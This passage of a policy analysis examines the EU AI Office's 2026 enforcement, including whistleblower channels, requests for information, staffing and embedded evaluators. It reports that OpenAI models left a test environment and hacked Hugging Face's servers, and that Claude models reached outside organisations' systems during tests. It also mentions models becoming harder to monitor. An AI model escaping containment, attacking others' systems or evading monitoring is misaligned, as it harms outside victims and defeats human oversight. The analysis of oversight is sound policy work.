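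ABC News does not report that any of the researchers contacted the AI Office, or say which country's law governed their contracts. Even if EU law had applied, the Directive would probably not have protected their contact with METR, which is neither a national authority nor an EU body. Telling an evaluator something in confidence is not public disclosure either. A report to METR would count if OpenAI had hired it to run its internal reporting channel, as companies are allowed to do, but investigating an incident is a different job. The researchers would also have to show that they had passed on information about a breach of a covered law, rather than the technical details an evaluator needs for its work.

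The non-retaliation promise in Measure 8.3 has the same limit, because it covers only information given to "competent authorities". More relevant here, Measure 8.3 also mentions letting staff challenge decisions about systemic risk and giving risk assessors enough independence, and elsewhere the Code calls for outside evaluators to have adequate information. If a signatory punished employees for being frank with an evaluator, the AI Office could ask how that fits with these provisions. If the employees had shared material that the evaluator didn't need to see, the company would have a good answer. The two sides' public statements don't settle which happened in this case.

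An employee in a similar position, with a contract under EU law, would gain protection by also sending evidence of a breach to the AI Office. If the company then dismissed them, it would have to prove its reasons in court. But it could cite their conversations with the evaluator as justified grounds, because the Directive wouldn't protect those. The evaluator's own staff could report the developer to the AI Office with the Directive's full protection if EU law governed their work, since the Directive covers breaches at organisations that people deal with through their jobs.

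## Whether the AI Office needs insiders: the first enforcement actions of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic were the first companies the AI Office questioned about specific incidents, and both had disclosed those incidents themselves. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that two of its models had left a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face's servers. Faegre Drinker's *AI briefing* identifies them as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful model that OpenAI had not released. Nine days later, after its own review, Anthropic said that some of its Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests.

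### Where the AI Office's information came from

Brando Benifei, an MEP who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post. He also urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). Commission officials, however, told reporters on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission privately before going public (Foo, 2026, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

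Both accounts may be true, since a confidential briefing to the Commission would not normally reach a member of Parliament. The officials' remarks do not make clear how much notice the companies gave, or whether these briefings were the formal serious incident reports that signatories of the Code of Practice must send within days.

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, dates the first formal requests to 24 August. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received them. The questions covered safety, security and training methods, and providers of models with systemic risk got more about their Article 55 duties. The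 AI Office could have drafted these requests from the text of the Act and a list of known providers.

By October the AI Office was asking about the incidents themselves. The two companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, cites a Euronews report of 14 October for this account. On the same day Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said in Dublin that the AI Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. She didn't name any companies, and five days earlier she had listed similar topics when describing the first round of requests, so her speech alone doesn't confirm the Euronews report.

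In November the Commission contacted both companies again. According to an article summarised by Uuk, a Commission spokesperson said it had asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. That question may have come from its advisers on the Scientific Panel. The Commission's *AI scientific panel* page records a special meeting of the panel on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents and the monitoring of models.

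On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open that month or be delayed until January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

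None of these reports attributes any part of the sequence to an insider. This is weak evidence that insiders played no part, because the AI Office promises them confidentiality and could have hidden a question based on a tip among those it sent to 30 companies in August. Still, the companies' own disclosures, documents and replies can explain nearly everything the AI Office did.

### Whether the Act covers incidents during testing

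Even if the Commission establishes what happened, it may have no case, because it is unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised this question, and Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) notes that legal experts disagree on the answer.

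The lawyers who doubt that the Act applied to the two incidents rely on Article 2, which excludes research, testing and development work on a model before the provider places it on the market. Both incidents happened during tests. The exclusion does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase seems to mean planned trials outside the laboratory, which would not include an escape.

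Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the Commission's preparations countered that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 gives this argument some support because it requires providers to assess systemic risks that stem from a model's development. That duty would have little effect if the Act covered nothing that happens before release.

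The answer could also differ between the two models. Faegre Drinker's description implies that GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale and the second model was not. If so, an exclusion for work done before a model reaches the market fits the second model much better than Sol. The Commission would then need to know what each model did, and OpenAI holds the records that show this.

European victims matter too, because Article 55 concerns systemic risks at EU level. This is probably why the Commission has kept asking about them. According to Uuk, the November open letter to EU leaders said that AI systems had attacked European IT systems in loss-of-control incidents. That month, the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic where the EU had been affected.

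The dispute also affects anyone thinking of reporting a containment failure. If the Act turned out not to apply, they would have to rely on the reasonable grounds test, and it would help that the Commission also appears to be considering their reading.

### What the AI Office would not know to ask

The open letter objected to the Act's reliance on self-declaration. The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain organised it, with support from two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The organisers want the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and the removal of models from the market. To address the reliance on self-declaration, they propose technical capacity to check providers' claims. The letter therefore gives good support to the view that the AI Office depends too much on providers, but only indirect support for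 relying on whistleblowers.

A better argument for insiders is that the breaches the AI Office has pursued so far were hard to keep secret for long, because the victims, Hugging Face and the three organisations in Anthropic's case, were outside the developers. Many serious breaches have no victim yet. If a company skipped its tests of whether a model would help with biological weapons, it would have no incident to report, and its safety framework would look the same as before. In *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI made a similar point about priorities, warning regulators not to neglect biological risks and loss of control just because there had been no visible "warning shot".

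The Commission's November question about the number of incidents is another example. Suppose a company replies that there were two, but an engineer there worked on a third. The engineer could tell the AI Office that the answer is false and roughly where to find the records. Without that tip, officials would have to suspect an omission and then search a vast number of test logs without knowing what they were looking for.

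However, insiders can report only what they have noticed. Anthropic announced its incidents after reviewing its own testing. If nobody had noticed them before the review, no employee could have told the AI Office earlier, and a duty to search old logs would have been more useful than a whistleblower tool.

### Whether insiders would come forward

AIWI supports its case for the tool with its 2025 survey of people at frontier AI companies. Its announcement of the tool quotes two anonymous respondents. One wanted a channel where people could be certain that sharing information was "both authorized and appropriate". The other thought a dedicated channel would make whistleblowing more normal.

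In that announcement, AIWI does not say how many people responded, how it found them or what it asked. Two favourable quotations cannot show how common these views are, and people who answer a whistleblowing organisation's survey are probably more sympathetic to whistleblowing than their colleagues. Still, the first respondent's answer suggests that worry about permission might hold some insiders back, and an employee who has just watched OpenAI dismiss three researchers over their handling of sensitive information has more reason to worry.

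Unlike the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the EU tool does not pay whistleblowers. AIWI cites the SEC as evidence that insiders will report to a foreign regulator, because a fifth of its whistleblower rewards in 2021 went to people outside the US. But those people had a chance of being paid. AIWI expects insiders abroad to use the EU tool because it is confidential, the AI Office has expertise, and they trust the office to enforce the rules. In November 2025, though, AIWI also listed enforcement as something the office had yet to prove.

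These reasons may not be enough for staff in California, who have little protection against retaliation and often receive a large part of their pay in shares. They can also report to the SEC, and AIWI says they do not automatically lose SEC protection by using the EU tool. But a rushed safety test or a missing training record often has nothing to do with what investors were told.

If the AI Office paid for reports, people with strong evidence would have a reason to accept the risk of reporting. But payment would also attract people with weak evidence, adding to the work of the three staff members who receive everything sent through the tool.

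### What the AI Office can learn without insiders

The AI Office already gets a lot of information from providers through routine supervision. Since August 2025 it has held technical discussions with providers of the most advanced models about how they assess and reduce risks. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* page calls these discussions its "first tool of choice" and says it may use formal powers where they are not sufficient. The AI Office roughly followed this approach in October, when it read what OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered, found it lacking and demanded more. Officials can recognise an inadequate answer without a source inside the company.

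The powers the AI Office gained in August also strengthened its position on model access, which the Commission previously had to negotiate. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* describes talks with OpenAI, which had approached the Commission, and more difficult talks with Anthropic. According to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Virkkunen told a member of Parliament that from August companies would have to comply with requests for information and, where necessary, for access to models.

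Officials with access to a model can test what it can do today, but they learn much less about the company's past decisions, for which they need documents or people. McNeil (2026) writes in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the Commission reserves the right to interview AI companies' staff during investigations. He does not mention that the omnibus limits this power to supervising AI systems. Even where interviews are possible, an employee who answers with the employer's knowledge is likely to be more careful than one writing anonymously.

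Alerts from the Scientific Panel can also supply leads. An alert needs the approval of only a simple majority of the panel's members, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. Most members are academics, so they are well placed to notice a dangerous capability in a released model but cannot see a company's internal decisions.

### Who would check the reports

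Insiders' reports can be wrong. An engineer may see that a model failed a safety test and never hear that another team fixed the problem the following week. Someone in a dispute with a manager may leave out facts that favor the company. The AI Office has to find out which reports are wrong.

The AI Office has few people to do this. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the unit that evaluates models at 36 staff in late July. Two days later, Soares reported slightly different figures from a Commission official: 145 staff in the whole office, including 38 on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counts 71 in the two units combined. With more than 30 companies answering the August requests, the two units have a little over two people for each company, and those people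 also have other work.

More staff may arrive in 2027. McNeil presented an additional 38 people as an expansion already under way, but Soares explains that the Commission had only proposed the posts and that they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Finding people to fill them may also be slow, as Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* suggests, although the office has attracted some leading technical researchers. Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the open letter, recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

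A shortage of staff limits the AI Office's ability to follow up vague reports much more than precise ones. If an insider claims that a company does not take safety seriously, officials could investigate for months without reaching a conclusion. If the insider names a test, its date and the file with the results, one request for information may be enough to settle the matter. A precise report therefore helps a small office more than a large one, which would have enough staff to search for the evidence itself.

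### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators now have some of the access that only employees used to have. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR had access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto them. The following month OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four publish independently within a scope agreed with OpenAI, which can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

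Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. The comparison overstates METR's independence, because bank examiners work for a public authority and the bank cannot remove them, while METR has access only as long as Anthropic allows it.

For some purposes, this kind of access works better than whistleblowing. Evaluators can see documents without any employee risking their job, and can judge them alongside evidence that an employee on one team may never see. If the evaluators publish a weakness, the AI Office can demand the related records under Article 91.

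But evaluators cannot fully replace insiders. A company that wanted to hide something could keep it out of the agreed scope, and even a thorough evaluator may not think to ask about it. Evaluators also depend on staff speaking frankly to them. In Korbak's account of his dismissal, which OpenAI disputes, the company objected to how he had communicated with METR. If employees elsewhere conclude that talking frankly to evaluators is dangerous, they will tell evaluators less and may see an anonymous report to the AI Office as safer.

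The Commission can avoid part of this problem by appointing its own experts to evaluate a model and setting the scope itself. But it needs a reason to choose one company over another, and it learns nothing from the arrangements at OpenAI and Anthropic about the other companies that received its requests in August. If a developer lets no outside evaluators in, the AI Office would have to base its questions on the company's own documents, public research and whatever staff were willing to report.
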